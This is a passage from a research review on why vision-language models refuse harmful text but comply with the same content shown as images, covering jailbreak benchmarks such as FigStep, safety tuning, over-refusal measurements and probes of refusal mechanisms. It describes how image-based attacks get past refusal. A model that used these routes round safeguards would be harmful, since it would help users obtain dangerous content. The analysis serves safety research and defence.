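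The 5,000 ordinary examples may be partly responsible. Most LLaVA training examples include a picture, and in nearly all of them the model does what the user asks. Mixed with text-only refusals, they could teach the model that it may refuse when there is no picture but should comply when there is one. Textual unlearning avoided this because its ordinary examples had no pictures either. Zong and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the two text datasets also differ in content.

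Ding, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, got better results from text. They tuned three models on SafeRLHF, the source of the harmful text in the unlearning experiment, and separately on VLGuard. FigStep attack success rates, in per cent, as judged by a newer version of Llama Guard:

| Model | Untreated | Text tuning | VLGuard tuning |
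|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.00 | 3.60 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 58.53 | 18.80 | 0.00 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 38.80 | 30.60 | 0.00 |

(The untreated figure for Qwen2-VL is probably a copying error, since the paper prints the same 58.53 as that model's score on MMStar, a test of general ability.)

Ding and colleagues' LLaVA result is close to what textual unlearning achieved on the 7-billion-parameter version, but they used ordinary supervised tuning. That suggests unlearning's special loss mattered less than it seemed to, and that the choice of text data may explain much of the difference from Zong and colleagues' result. Scoring probably explains some of it too, because Zong and colleagues used phrase matching, and some of the replies in their 87% may have been harmless. Ding and colleagues also apparently paired each text example with an all-black picture. If so, their model was trained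 to refuse with image tokens present, unlike the text-only tuning in Zong and colleagues' study, and the run was not strictly text-only.

InternVL2.5's results are harder to explain. Text tuning barely changed its attack success rate on FigStep but cut it from 15.58% to 2.54% on MM-SafetyBench, even though the typed requests in both tests are neutral. The rate on JailBreakV fell from 18.57% to 6.37%. Text data therefore gave this model a good deal of protection against harmful images, but image data gave it more. Tuning on a version of VLGuard with rewritten answers brought the rate down to 0.60% on FigStep, 0.66% on MM-SafetyBench and 3.67% on JailBreakV.

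Qwen2-VL and InternVL2.5 date from 2024. Later models have had more training on images, so they may not show the same gaps. All the text-only runs above use unlearning or supervised tuning. Preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, may give different results.

### Does the training need harmful pictures?

The cleanest way to find out what pictures contribute would be to take one safety dataset and train on it with and without them. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, come close. They kept VLGuard's text but replaced its pictures with unrelated harmless ones. In another experiment they dropped the harmful content altogether. They took 2,000 examples from LLaVA-Med, a medical dataset, replaced each answer with a flat refusal, and mixed these with 5,000 ordinary examples. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B,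 in per cent:

| Training | MM-SafetyBench, attack success | FigStep, attack success | Harmless XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.37 | 100.00 | 92.00 |
| VLGuard | 0.18 | 0.00 | 77.20 |
| VLGuard text with unrelated pictures | 0.18 | 0.00 | 79.20 |
| Refusals of harmless medical questions | 5.60 | 0.20 | 90.40 |

XSTest is a set of typed questions that includes harmless ones with alarming words in them, such as how to kill a Python process.

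Swapping the pictures made almost no difference here or in two of the other three models. The exception was LLaVA-NeXT with a Llama 3 backbone, where the FigStep attack success rate was 0% with the original pictures and 38.4% with the swapped ones. So in most cases, the model didn't need examples of harmful pictures. It may still have needed examples of refusals with some picture attached, but the comparison had no run without pictures to test this.

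The medical experiment goes further because neither the pictures nor the requests were harmful. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to a "compliance bias". Ordinary training on pictures contains hardly any refusals, so the model learns to always answer when there is an image. In their view, the backbone can still detect harmful requests, and a few examples of refusal are enough to make it refuse them again.

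They support this with a calculation. Refusals made up 28.57% of the training mix. A model that could not distinguish harmful picture prompts from harmless ones would refuse roughly that share of everything, so about 70% of attacks would still succeed, and its scores on ordinary picture questions would fall by 15 to 20 points. Instead, nearly all the attacks failed, and accuracy on two sets of ordinary questions hardly changed. The model must therefore have been distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones.

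However, the model could have learned to refuse inputs that look unfamiliar, rather than inputs that are harmful. FigStep and MM-SafetyBench inputs have an unusual format, such as a picture of a numbered list with empty items. The refusals in training came from medical pictures, which also look unlike LLaVA's usual data. LLaVA-1.5-7B does show signs of refusing unfamiliar inputs. After training on the medical refusals, it still complied with 99.9% of requests from its original training data, but with only 88.4% from MMInstruct, a different instruction set. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the many requests for image descriptions in the medical data. Testing the model on FigStep-style pictures that contain harmless requests would help to decide between the explanations.

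The content of the safety data also seems to matter when refusals are rare. When Wang and colleagues repeated LLaVA's full second training stage with refusals of harmless questions as 5% of the data, the attack success rate stayed at 99.8% on FigStep and fell only to about 60% on MM-SafetyBench. Zong and colleagues mixed VLGuard, which contains real safety examples with pictures, into the same stage. It made up just 0.3% of the data, but their FigStep rate fell from 90.40% to zero. Wang and colleagues are right that carefully chosen data matter less than people assumed, but their strongest results come from short tuning runs in which more than a quarter of the examples are refusals.

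### The price of training on pictures

Ding and colleagues found that VLGuard's protection came with a lot of over-refusal in newer models. They used MSSBench, which pairs the same harmless-looking question with different pictures, so that answering is safe in one case and risky in the other. On the safe cases, Qwen2-VL and InternVL2.5 responded appropriately more than 99% of the time, both untreated and after text tuning. After VLGuard tuning, the rates fell to 64.37% and 63.33%.

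Ding and colleagues then asked the VLGuard-tuned models the same safe questions with a plain white picture. Qwen2-VL refused 42.15% of them, compared with 17.62% without a picture. InternVL2.5 refused 48.65% with the white picture and 37.95% without. Much of what these models learned from VLGuard was to refuse more often when given any picture, even a blank one.

Ding and colleagues undid part of the damage by having a larger model rewrite VLGuard's refusals so that each one reasoned about why the input was unsafe. The share of safe cases handled well rose to 91.19% for Qwen2-VL and 88.33% for InternVL2.5, while FigStep attack success stayed below 1%. Text tuning still did less damage, but it left models almost unable to spot the risky half of MSSBench, where InternVL2.5 responded safely 1% of the time.

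Adding ordinary examples to the safety training also reduces over-refusal, and text examples seem to work as well as ones with pictures. When Zong and colleagues tuned LLaVA-1.5 on VLGuard alone, it answered only 41.60% of the harmless XSTest questions, down from 91.20%. It answered 80.80% when they added 5,000 ordinary LLaVA examples, and 81.10% when they instead added 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a text-only instruction set. Both versions still refused about 99% of VLGuard's harmful pictures. XSTest has no pictures, though, so this doesn't show that ordinary text would fix the over-refusal that Ding and colleagues saw with a white square.

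### Harm learned from pictures

If safety can spread from text to images, damage to safety might spread between them too. Zong and colleagues tested whether safety is damaged by the training that turns a language model into a vision-language model. They gave the same text-only questions to LLaVA-1.5-7B and to Vicuna, its backbone. The attack success rate on harmful instructions from AdvBench rose from 3.28% for Vicuna to 6.45% for LLaVA, and on the unsafe half of XSTest it rose from 9.50% to 26.50%. LLaVA also answered more of the harmless XSTest questions, 91.20% against 74.00%, so training had made it more compliant in general. This effect is larger than the one Xu and colleagues saw on captions, where adding vision made the backbones at most three points worse.

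Llama Guard flagged 247 examples in LLaVA's training data as unsafe. When Zong and colleagues retrained without them, the XSTest rate fell only to 22.50%, so harmful examples explain a small part of the damage at most. The experiment also doesn't show that images caused the damage, because LLaVA's training data include ShareGPT, a collection of text-only chatbot conversations, and some of the harmful content Llama Guard found was jailbreak prompts of the kind people type to chatbots.

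In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) tuned Gemma 3 4B on photographs of faces paired with leading questions and racist answers. They then tested it on unrelated material: 150 general text prompts and 250 questions about everyday pictures. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for misalignment, a broad measure of harmful, deceptive or biased behaviour, and they kept the worst of three answers to each question. The tuned model averaged 41.19 on text and 70.71 on pictures. When they tuned it with much smaller LoRA matrices, it scored 1.19 on text, about as low as an untuned model, but 39.12 on pictures.

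The training data were image-text pairs, so the harm spread from pictures with text to text alone, not from text to images, and it was much weaker on text alone. This fits Zong and colleagues' comparison, where refusals learned without pictures worked best without pictures. Behaviour seems to be strongest on the kind of input it was learned on.

Gulati and Raval conclude that safety tests using only text may badly underestimate the damage in a vision-language model. The result with the small matrices supports them, since a model that behaved badly with pictures would have passed a text-only check. The size of the gap is less certain, because the two test sets contain different questions, which may explain some of the difference. The tuning also altered the vision part of the model, which can only affect how it handles inputs that include a picture. And the paper reports the same score, 39.12,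 and the same margin of error for a separate experiment in which only 10% of the training data were harmful, so one of the two figures is probably a mistake.

Further training on about 2,000 safe examples from an unrelated domain undid some of the damage, lowering the score on pictures from 70.71 to 40.79. The model scored 1.37 before any tuning.

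## Why does refusal fail when the same content arrives as an image?

In Xu and colleagues' example, LLaVA-1.6 described a revolver down to the likely calibre of the bullets, so it had plainly identified what was in the picture. That leaves two explanations for why it didn't refuse. The model may not have recognized the picture as the kind of content it had learned to refuse in text (the recognition explanation), or it may have recognized the harm and answered anyway (the non-refusal explanation).

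If the model fails to recognize harm in a picture, its hidden states for harmful and harmless pictures should look much alike, at least in whatever respect triggers refusal. If it recognizes the harm but fails to refuse, it should be possible to tell harmful pictures from harmless ones by their hidden states, even when the model goes on to describe the harmful ones.

A model's written answers can't settle why refusal fails. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) uses an AI judge to rate each answer separately on whether it withheld the requested help and whether it showed awareness of the harm. An answer that shows awareness but still helps counts as "informed compliance", and the non-refusal explanation predicts answers of this kind. An answer that declines without showing awareness is a "blind refusal". But the judge treats the harm as missed whenever the answer doesn't mention it, and a model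 could fail to mention harm that its hidden states represent. Most of the useful evidence therefore comes from inside the models.

### Where refusal happens in text

Xu and colleagues defend the recognition explanation, and they start by asking where in the model refusal happens when the harm is in text.

At the last layer, a language model multiplies the hidden state of the final token by a matrix $W$ to get a score for every word in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next word. Xu and colleagues apply the same matrix to the earlier layers too:

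$$P_j(x) = \text{softmax}(W H_j)$$

Here $H_j$ is the final token's hidden state at layer $j$, and $P_j(x)$ is the probability that this layer would give to the word $x$. This works reasonably well because each layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it, so a vector from partway through is in much the same format as the last one. They then compute how much each word grew from one layer to the next:

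$$D_j(x) = \log \frac{P_j(x)}{P_{j-1}(x)}$$

Suppose that between two layers the probability of "The" rises from 0.20 to 0.30 and that of "sorry" rises from 0.001 to 0.02. "Sorry" has the higher growth score, 3.00 against 0.41, even though "The" is still 15 times as likely. Xu and colleagues find the first layer where the word with the highest growth score is an apology word, such as "sorry" or "apologize". They take this to be the layer where refusal switches on. They repeat this for many harmful captions that the model refused, which gives a band of layers from the earliest they find to the latest.

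The weak point of the search is its prompt, which includes an added instruction to respond with "Sorry but I cannot..." if the input contains toxic content. Apology words may start growing where the model carries out this written instruction, which may not be where its trained refusal operates. One could check by telling the model to answer harmful inputs with some arbitrary word. If that word started growing in the same band, the search would be finding where the model applies a rule it has just read.

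Xu and colleagues' next experiment is better evidence because it changes what the model does. They used GPT-4o to pick out the harmful words in each caption and measured how much of the final token's attention went to those words. (Attention is the step in each layer where a token takes in information from earlier tokens.) The share peaked in the same band. They then blocked attention to the harmful words in five layers at a time and measured the defence success rate, averaged over the seven categories of content. The rate fell most when they blocked the layers in the band.

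So refusal of harmful text seems to depend on the model processing the harmful words in particular layers. But the model may use those layers to process content words for any task. Blocking "gun" there might damage a summary of the caption just as much, and running the same test on an ordinary task would show whether the layers matter specifically for refusal. Either way, the result is about text, so it doesn't favour either explanation of why refusal fails with images.

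### Giving the picture its caption's hidden states

Xu and colleagues compare the averaged hidden states of each image with those of its caption. In the layers responsible for refusal, the cosine similarity between the two is well below the similarity CLIP gives the same pairs. They conclude that these layers can't extract meaning from an image as they do from text, and so can't detect whether the image is harmful.

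The comparison with CLIP doesn't support that conclusion. CLIP was trained to give a picture a higher cosine with its own caption than with other captions, and the backbone wasn't, so their cosines aren't on the same scale. A fairer baseline would be the backbone's own similarity between a picture and another picture's caption. A low cosine also isn't necessarily a training fault. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) argues that no linear map can fully align existing representations of images and language, because the two carry different information. Two photographs can look alike, for example, but have quite different captions. The evidence comes from existing models, but the paper attributes the mismatch to the data and predicts that it will persist at any scale, though partial alignment is possible. If that's right, some gap between a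 picture and its caption will remain even as models improve.

Xu and colleagues' strongest experiment changes the hidden states. They take the average hidden state of the caption at layer $j$ and add it to every image token at that layer:

$$I_j^k \leftarrow I_j^k + \text{mean}(T_j)$$

where $I_j^k$ is the hidden state of the $k$-th image token and $T_j$ holds those of the caption. They do this in five layers at a time. The models then refuse harmful pictures much more often, and the gain is largest in the band found with text. Xu and colleagues read this as proof that poor alignment was what blocked refusal, and went on to design a training method that pulls the two kinds of hidden state together.

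However, adding the caption's hidden state both moves the picture's representation towards text and gives the model a text description of the harm, so either could cause a refusal. In the invented two-number model from earlier, a harmful text request had the hidden state (4, 6) and a refusal score of 7.2, the matching picture had (6, 1) and a score of 4.4, and the model refused anything above 5.3. Adding the two hidden states gives (10, 7), which scores 11.6, so the model refuses. The cosine with the text also rises from 0.68 to 0.93, as the alignment explanation predicts.

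A landscape photograph with the hidden state (4, −3) scores zero. Adding the same harmful caption gives (8, 3), which scores 7.2, so the model refuses even though the picture added nothing to the score. A real model is less direct, because the caption goes into the image tokens and has to reach the final token through attention, but the caption could still cause the refusal by itself. Adding gun captions to landscapes would be a useful control. If the model refused those too, the text would be causing the refusals.

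The experiment rules out one version of the recognition explanation, that LLaVA-1.6 lacked information about what the picture showed. Xu and colleagues generated the captions with LLaVA-NeXT, another name for the LLaVA-1.6 family, so a model of the same kind had already extracted everything in the caption from the picture. The experiment doesn't show whether that information failed to reach the layers that matter for refusal or reached them too weakly to have an effect. If it reached them too weakly, adding text with a strong harmful signal would also make the model refuse, and the non-refusal explanation would predict the same result.

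### A refusal signal in models that answer

A more direct test of the non-refusal explanation is to look for traces of refusal in models while they process harmful pictures. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) did this with LLaVA-1.6, CogVLM and Qwen-VL-Chat in *HiddenDetect*. Like Xu and colleagues, they converted the final token's hidden state at each layer into scores over the vocabulary. They then measured how similar those scores were to a list of words associated with refusals.

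They began the list with words that came up often when a model refused harmful pairs of images and text, such as "sorry". They then looked at the five highest-scoring words at each layer and added any related ones, repeating until they found few new words. The refusal vector $r$ has a 1 for each word on the list and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. With $h_l$ for the vocabulary scores at layer $l$, the refusal score is the cosine

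$$F_l = \frac{h_l \cdot r}{\|h_l\|\,\|r\|}$$

The 20 entries in the printed list include "illegal", "dangerous", "deadly" and "criminal" as well as "sorry" and "unfortunately". A high score can therefore mean that the model is starting to refuse, or only that it has recognized something as dangerous. Either would be evidence against the recognition explanation.

To choose which layers to use, Jiang and colleagues ran six unsafe and six safe example prompts, four of each with a picture. At each layer, they subtracted the safe prompts' average refusal score from the unsafe prompts' average. The difference grew in the middle layers and shrank towards the end. They kept the layers where it was larger than at the final layer. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6, these were layers 16 to 29. They then score each input by the area under its refusal-score curve across those layers and classify it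 as unsafe if the area is above a threshold.

The results are given as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect detector would give 1.

| Model | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep pictures |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0.997 | 0.846 |
| CogVLM | 0.991 | 0.823 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.910 | 0.764 |

Xu and colleagues found that two of these models, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen-VL-Chat, refuse fewer than 6% of harmful pictures in any category. The hidden states still separate harmful inputs from harmless ones well, which favours the explanation that the models register the harm but fail to refuse. How well they separate them depends on the layers used. When Jiang and colleagues left out the selected layers, the AUROC on FigStep pictures fell to 0.502, about chance, for the model in that test.

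There is good reason to discount the numbers somewhat. All the harmless inputs with pictures came from MM-Vet, a test of general ability whose inputs look nothing like MM-SafetyBench's pictures or FigStep's numbered lists, so a score that detected only the format would do well here without detecting harm. Several of the unsafe examples used to select the layers also have the same formats as the test inputs. FigStep's images consist of written words, and MM-SafetyBench's partly do, so the model may have been reading harmful text off the image. The results are therefore weaker evidence about photographs with no words in them.

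The paper also has an inconsistency that affects how to interpret the score. Jiang and colleagues plot FigStep and MM-Vet inputs by this score, which is how far their hidden states lie along the refusal vector. They report that harmful and harmless inputs are furthest apart at layers 22 to 24, where the *harmless* inputs lie further towards refusal. They also say that many harmful inputs still score lower than harmless ones at the final layer. Unless this is an error in the text, the harmful and harmless inputs differ in some way other than refusal.

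They ran one test of whether the selected layers affect refusal. They strengthened the weights of layers 16 to 29 and gave the model harmless requests containing alarming words, each with a harmless picture. The model refused 33 requests with its original weights, 47 with the weights strengthened by 10%, and 49 with them strengthened by 20%. So these layers do influence refusal, although all the added refusals were mistakes. The test can't show that the layers respond to harm in images, because none of the pictures was harmful.

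Jiang and colleagues also measured where in the model the refusal score peaks. For plainly phrased harmful requests, the score was strong at every layer, with or without a matching picture. For requests worded to get around refusal, it was weaker and peaked at a later layer, and adding generated pictures moved the peak later still. They found that attacks succeed more often when the peak comes late. On this account, the model begins to detect the harm, but too late or too weakly to change the answer. This is a version of the non-refusal explanation, but it leaves open what happens in the earlier layers.

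### Does refusal happen before the model understands the picture?

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* that the parts of the model responsible for refusal act in early layers, before the model has fully understood the input, and that its later understanding does not influence the answer. They tested MiniGPT-v2, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL.

They first looked for attention heads that matter for refusal. Each layer has many heads, which carry out attention in parallel. Using 100 harmful inputs that the model had refused, they switched off one head at a time and measured how far this rotated the main direction of the activations at the last layer. They repeated this with 100 ordinary picture questions and discarded the heads that mattered most for those. The ten most important remaining heads were mostly in earlier layers. Switching off the top five made the models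 comply with many of the inputs they had refused, raising attack success by 67 points for MiniGPT-v2 and 59 for LLaVA-1.5. The average increase across all three models was 47 points, which implies about 15 for Qwen-VL.

(These were unusual inputs. In Wang and colleagues' main test, LLaVA-1.5 complied with 97.86% of the 1,680 MM-SafetyBench questions, which leaves about 36 refusals. The 100 refused examples presumably came partly from other versions of the benchmark, where the harm may have been easier to spot.)

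To find the layer where understanding develops, they plotted the final token's activations in two dimensions. In MiniGPT-v2, harmful and harmless inputs were mixed in the early layers, separated around layer 15, and mixed again in the deeper layers. They also converted each layer's hidden state into its five most likely words and measured the share that were readable. This share rose steadily after layer 15 in MiniGPT-v2 and LLaVA-1.5 and after layer 18 in Qwen-VL. They interpret the layers after that point as putting the model's understanding into words, and believe the distinction between harmful and harmless inputs gets lost there.

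Their defence moves the later understanding back to an earlier layer. At each token, they replace the earlier hidden state $H_s$ with its projection onto the later one, $H_f$:

$$H_s \leftarrow \frac{\langle H_s, H_f \rangle}{\langle H_f, H_f \rangle}\, H_f$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. If the earlier state is (3, 1) and the later one is (1, 1), the fraction is 4/2, and the new state is (2, 2). It points in the later state's direction, but its length still depends on the earlier state. The projection is from layer 15 to layer 13 in MiniGPT-v2 and LLaVA-1.5, and from layer 18 to layer 17 in Qwen-VL.

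With this defence, attack success on LLaVA-1.5 fell from 97.86% to 0.64% on MM-SafetyBench and from 95.20% to zero on FigStep, and accuracy on ordinary picture questions barely changed. But Wang and colleagues also train a linear probe, a small classifier, on the scores the model gives to possible first words, using about 330 labelled inputs. The system rejects any input the probe labels harmful, so it doesn't rely on the model's own refusal. The drop in attack success therefore mostly shows that a probe can detect the harm, and we need to know how well the probe does without the projection.

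Wang and colleagues tested this on harmful and harmless inputs with similar formats, which also deals with much of the objection to the HiddenDetect results. They trained each probe on only ten examples. The table shows the probe's accuracy next to how often the untreated models complied with harmful inputs in the main test, all in per cent:

| Model | MM-SafetyBench, complied | MM-SafetyBench pairs, probe alone | MM-SafetyBench pairs, probe and projection | VLGuard pairs, probe alone | VLGuard pairs, probe and projection |
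|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-v2 | 98.93 | 98.58 | 99.38 | 70.92 | 93.09 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 97.86 | 97.04 | 97.48 | 90.30 | 96.47 |
| Qwen-VL | 91.49 | 94.55 | 95.21 | 88.02 | 93.71 |

On MM-SafetyBench, the probe alone is right at least 94% of the time, and the projection adds less than a percentage point. The untreated models' outputs therefore already contain enough information to classify most of these inputs as harmful or harmless, even though the models comply with nearly all the harmful ones. This is the strongest support for the non-refusal explanation among the results on still images. It also counts against Wang and colleagues' claim that the distinction is lost in the later layers, since the probe detects it at the very end of the model.

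The results on VLGuard are less favourable. The projection clearly helps there, so the untreated outputs held less usable information about harm, as the recognition explanation would predict. LLaVA-1.5's 90.30% is misleading because the same probe had an AUROC of 50 on a scale of 0 to 100, so it ranked harmful and harmless inputs no better than chance. It presumably classified nearly everything as harmful in a test set of mostly harmful inputs. The recognition explanation therefore looks better for LLaVA-1.5 on VLGuard.

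The probe's success on the MM-SafetyBench pairs may come from text that the model has read, because the version used in these tests writes the harmful phrase in the image. A probe can also detect information about harm in the hidden states that, like information about the picture's background colour, has no effect on whether the model refuses.

The claim that safety acts before understanding has weaker support. The layers Wang and colleagues connect are only one or two apart, and changing them makes little difference. In LLaVA-1.5, projecting from layer 15 to layer 17 puts the "safety" layer after the layer where understanding is supposed to mature, yet overall accuracy was 95.73%, compared with 98.52% for their preferred setting. In Qwen-VL, they moved both layers much earlier, projecting from layer 7 to layer 6, and still got 96.53%. If refusal failed because a particular early stage ran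 too soon, one would expect the choice of layers to matter more.

Jiang and colleagues' range of layers 16 to 29 is also later than the layers Wang and colleagues picked out. Both findings can be right, because Wang and colleagues' concerns heads that affect refusal when switched off, while Jiang and colleagues' concerns layers where refusal words become visible. An early layer could begin a refusal that shows up in words only in later layers.

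### When models do refuse a picture

These experiments used models that almost never refuse harmful pictures, so they can't show how such refusals work. Li and colleagues found that several of the newer models they tested often refuse harmful pictures, and they searched those models for the individual neurons responsible. A neuron here is a single number in the vectors that a layer computes.

They looked for neurons whose values differ between harmful requests that the model refused and safe requests that it answered. Then they set each of these neurons to its average value on safe requests and checked whether the model became less likely to start its answer with a refusal. They compared the effect with that of 300 control neurons. Because other neurons can take over when one stops working, they ran the search three times, each time with the neurons already found switched off.

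With text requests, the search found between 48 and 130 neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the total on average. With harmful pictures and a neutral request, it found between zero and nine. It found none in Gemma-4-31B, although that model refused more than 90% of those pictures.

Li and colleagues then switched off the text neurons and gave the models harmful pictures with the neutral request. Refusal fell by 20 points on average, and by 32.7 points, from 93.4%, in Qwen3.5-9B. Switching off the neurons found with pictures had no consistent effect, though refusal rose by 5 points on average. So when these models refuse a picture, the refusal depends partly on the same neurons as refusal of text. This fits the idea that models refuse a picture when its content reaches the mechanism built for text. It doesn't explain why the content of other pictures fails to reach that mechanism, because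 a missing signal and a weak one would both leave the text neurons inactive.

The neurons may also control refusal less than they seem to. In some of the models, switching them off mostly removed stock phrases such as "I cannot", and the model still declined in other words. Li and colleagues used a judge model to count refusals in their main results, so those figures shouldn't depend on phrasing.

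They conclude that safety is concentrated for text and spread out for images, and they support this with a second analysis of directions in the hidden states. In Qwen2.5-VL, removing the five directions that best separate harmful from safe text lowered refusal by 5 points, and removing 100 lowered it by 7. For images, removing five lowered it by 33 points, and removing 50 lowered it by 53. Because removing more text directions added so little, they infer that five directions capture text safety. But a total effect of 7 points is so small that the text directions may have missed most of what produces refusal. Removing 50 random directions also lowered refusal of images by 25 points, nearly half the effect of removing the 50 chosen ones.

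### How strong is the signal?

A model could register harm more weakly in a picture than in text, and refuse only when the signal is strong enough. The signal can also vary between pictures. In preliminary work, *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that pictures that only implied a harmful object, by putting a harmless one in its place, activated the refusal direction in late layers much less than pictures that showed the harmful object.

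Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *V-DEAL*, compared harmful videos with harmful text in six models that take video, and also tested whether the models understood what they saw. They used 5,020 video samples and gave the models eight frames from each. When the typed request was openly harmful, the average attack success rate was 35.84%. When it was a harmless-sounding request on the same subject, the rate rose to 48.33% and the refusal rate fell from 53.05% to 14.22%. They then asked the models to label four attributes of each video and to summarise it. Finally, they computed a refusal direction from other datasets and measured how far each input lay along it. The scores are on a different scale for each model, so only comparisons along a row mean anything:

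| Model | Labels correct (%) | Attack success, harmful video and harmless request (%) | Refusal score, harmless text | Refusal score, harmful text | Refusal score, harmful video and harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 94.8 | 59.1 | −0.06 | 0.08 | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 93.3 | 42.7 | −0.11 | 0.01 | −0.13 |
| InternVideo2.5-8B | 95.0 | 36.1 | 18.17 | 30.88 | 20.70 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.5 | 49.1 | −19.29 | 3.69 | −0.16 |
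| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 88.5 | 47.8 | −8.13 | 41.97 | 10.79 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 81.1 | 55.2 | 4.16 | 23.94 | 9.72 |

The models labelled the videos well, and better labelling wasn't associated with fewer successful attacks. This argues against the simplest recognition explanation, that models fail to refuse because they can't tell what the videos show. But a correct label doesn't prove that a model recognises the content as harmful.

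In every model, a harmful video paired with a harmless request scored lower than harmful text. In the last four rows of the table it scored higher than harmless text, so the video pushed those models towards refusal. In InternVideo2.5, it scored about a fifth of the way from harmless to harmful text. In InternVL3.5, it scored more than four fifths of the way, but the model refused only 10.1% of these inputs, compared with 82.7% of the harmful text. Either refusal starts only near the top of that range, or the score leaves out something that affects refusal.

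In the two Qwen models, the video had an even lower refusal score than harmless text. Harmless text is a poor baseline for these models. Qwen2-VL refused 91% of the harmless requests and Qwen2.5-VL refused 57%, probably because the requests asked about a video that wasn't attached. A model that declines for that reason may well have a raised refusal score.

Zhang and colleagues then tried a prompt that told the models to summarise what the video showed and to consider that evidence when deciding whether answering was safe. With no training, the prompt cut average attack success from 48.33% to 0.80% on half the test set. The models had evidently perceived enough of the harm to refuse once told to use it, which supports the non-refusal explanation. But the prompt also made them describe the video in words first, so they had a text account of the harm when they decided. Xu and colleagues' experiment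 also supplied a text description, but here each model had to write its own.

In that test, InternVideo2.5 refused 99.1% of the inputs with the new prompt and 100% once Zhang and colleagues added eight worked examples. Because all the inputs were harmful, a model that refused every video would have scored just as well.

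## Can training make the model treat an image like its description in words?

Training can partly make a model treat an image like its description in words. In the best-documented attempt, a vision-language model refused 31% of gun pictures, compared with 2% for an ordinary model of the same kind and 52% for the language backbone when it read the same content in words. Another approach with the same aim adds learned vectors to the input without changing the model's weights. A third has the model describe the picture in text before it answers, which helped older models a good deal but did little for most newer ones.

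### Pulling the picture towards its caption

Xu and colleagues argue that models fail to refuse harmful images because the hidden states of pictures don't match those of text. They designed a training method, Text-Guided vision-language Alignment (TGA), that rewards the model for producing the right caption, as ordinary training does, and also for reducing this mismatch.

Every training image gets two pieces of text. One is a caption that a model generates for it. The other is a related text, retrieved from a corpus of about 1.16 million. TGA takes the average hidden state of the image tokens, of the caption and of the retrieved text at each layer. With $I_j$, $C_j$ and $R_j$ for these averages at layer $j$, the loss for that layer is

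$$L_j = -\cos(I_j, C_j) + \log\left(1 + e^{-(\cos(I_j, C_j) - \cos(R_j, C_j))}\right)$$

The first term rewards similarity between the image and its caption. The second grows when the image is less similar to the caption than the retrieved text is.

Suppose that at some layer the image has a cosine similarity of 0.4 to the caption, and the retrieved text has a similarity of 0.7. The first term of the loss is −0.4. The image's similarity is 0.3 lower than the retrieved text's, so the second term is log(1 + e^0.3), or about 0.85. The loss is the sum of the two, about 0.45. If training raises the image's similarity to 0.8, the first term falls to −0.8, the second to about 0.64, and the loss to about −0.16.

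Xu and colleagues' diagnosis had no baseline for judging the cosine between a picture and its caption. The retrieved text supplies one from the same backbone. If two differently worded texts on one subject have a cosine of 0.7, then 0.4 is low for a picture and its caption, and 0.8 is high.

But the retrieved text has only a limited influence on the training. In the example, raising the image's similarity to the caption by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.016 at the start and 0.015 at the end, compared with 0.010 each time with the first term alone. So the second term increases the pull towards the caption by about half, and this extra pull is almost as strong after the image has become more similar to the caption than the retrieved text is.

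The loss also doesn't penalize an image for resembling the wrong caption. Different texts can have similar average hidden states just because they are all text. Training could therefore lower the loss by making an image's hidden states more like those of text in general, without bringing them closer to what its own caption says. That might still help with refusal, but it would not be what Xu and colleagues were trying to achieve.

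### How much refusal came across?

In Xu and colleagues' tests, TGA refused 30.83% of the gun pictures, while LLaVA-1.6 refused 1.95%. The Mistral-7B backbone refused 52.46% when given captions instead of the pictures. TGA's scores on general tests of picture understanding stayed about the same.

TGA includes no training in refusing harmful pictures, so any refusals must come from what the backbone learned on text. The backbone's own refusal rate is therefore the natural comparison. If the model treated each picture exactly like its caption, it would refuse about 52% of the gun pictures, and TGA got about 59% of the way to that rate. A model that refused much more often than its backbone would be doing so for some other reason, and it would be worth checking whether it had started to refuse pictures in general.

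Measured this way, TGA did well, though it still described more than two thirds of the gun pictures. A backbone that refuses more gives TGA more refusals to transfer. Qwen-7B-Chat refused 86% of the gun captions, so building TGA on it would show whether the 59% holds with a stricter backbone.

The backbone's over-refusals should carry over to images too. Mistral-7B refused about a third of the captions about alcohol, so a model built on it should also refuse some harmless pictures of people drinking. General tests of image understanding wouldn't detect this.

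(TGA looks better still next to the 40.22% of Xu and colleagues' dedicated image filter. But the other figures in the filter's table repeat a column of results on role-play attacks, so it probably contains a copying error.)

About 5,000 of the texts in the retrieval corpus, less than half a per cent, are harmful. But retrieval selects texts related to the picture, so a picture of a gun is more likely than most to be matched with one of them. TGA therefore uses harmful text, even though it uses no examples of refusing harmful pictures. Xu and colleagues ran an ablation without retrieved text but don't give refusal rates for it, so it is hard to say how much of the 30.83% depends on retrieval. That ablation also removes the harmless texts, so measuring the effect of the harmful ones would require keeping retrieval and removing only those 5,000.

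TGA's lead over textual unlearning is also uncertain. Xu and colleagues present one of their baselines, which refused 21.42% of the gun pictures, as textual unlearning. But they label it "Unlearn-FigS", Chakraborty and colleagues' name for unlearning on the FigStep *images*, which did much worse than the text-only version in Chakraborty and colleagues' own tests. If the label is correct, Xu and colleagues compared TGA with the weaker method. It isn't obvious that the text-only version would have done better here, though, because it trains a model not to answer harmful questions, while Xu and colleagues tested whether the model would describe a picture.

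### Learned vectors in the input

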